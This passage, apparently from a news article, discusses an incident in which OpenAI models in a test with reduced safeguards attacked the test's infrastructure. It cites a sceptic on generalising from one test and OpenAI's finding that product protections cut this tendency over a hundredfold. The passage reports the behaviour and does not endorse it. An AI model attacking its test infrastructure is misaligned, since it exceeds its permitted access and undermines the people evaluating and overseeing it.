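Dubach makes the strongest sceptical point, that we cannot infer how often agents will behave like this from a single unusual test with reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack the test's infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Those protections help only when they are switched on, and OpenAI had left them off in July to measure what the models could do.
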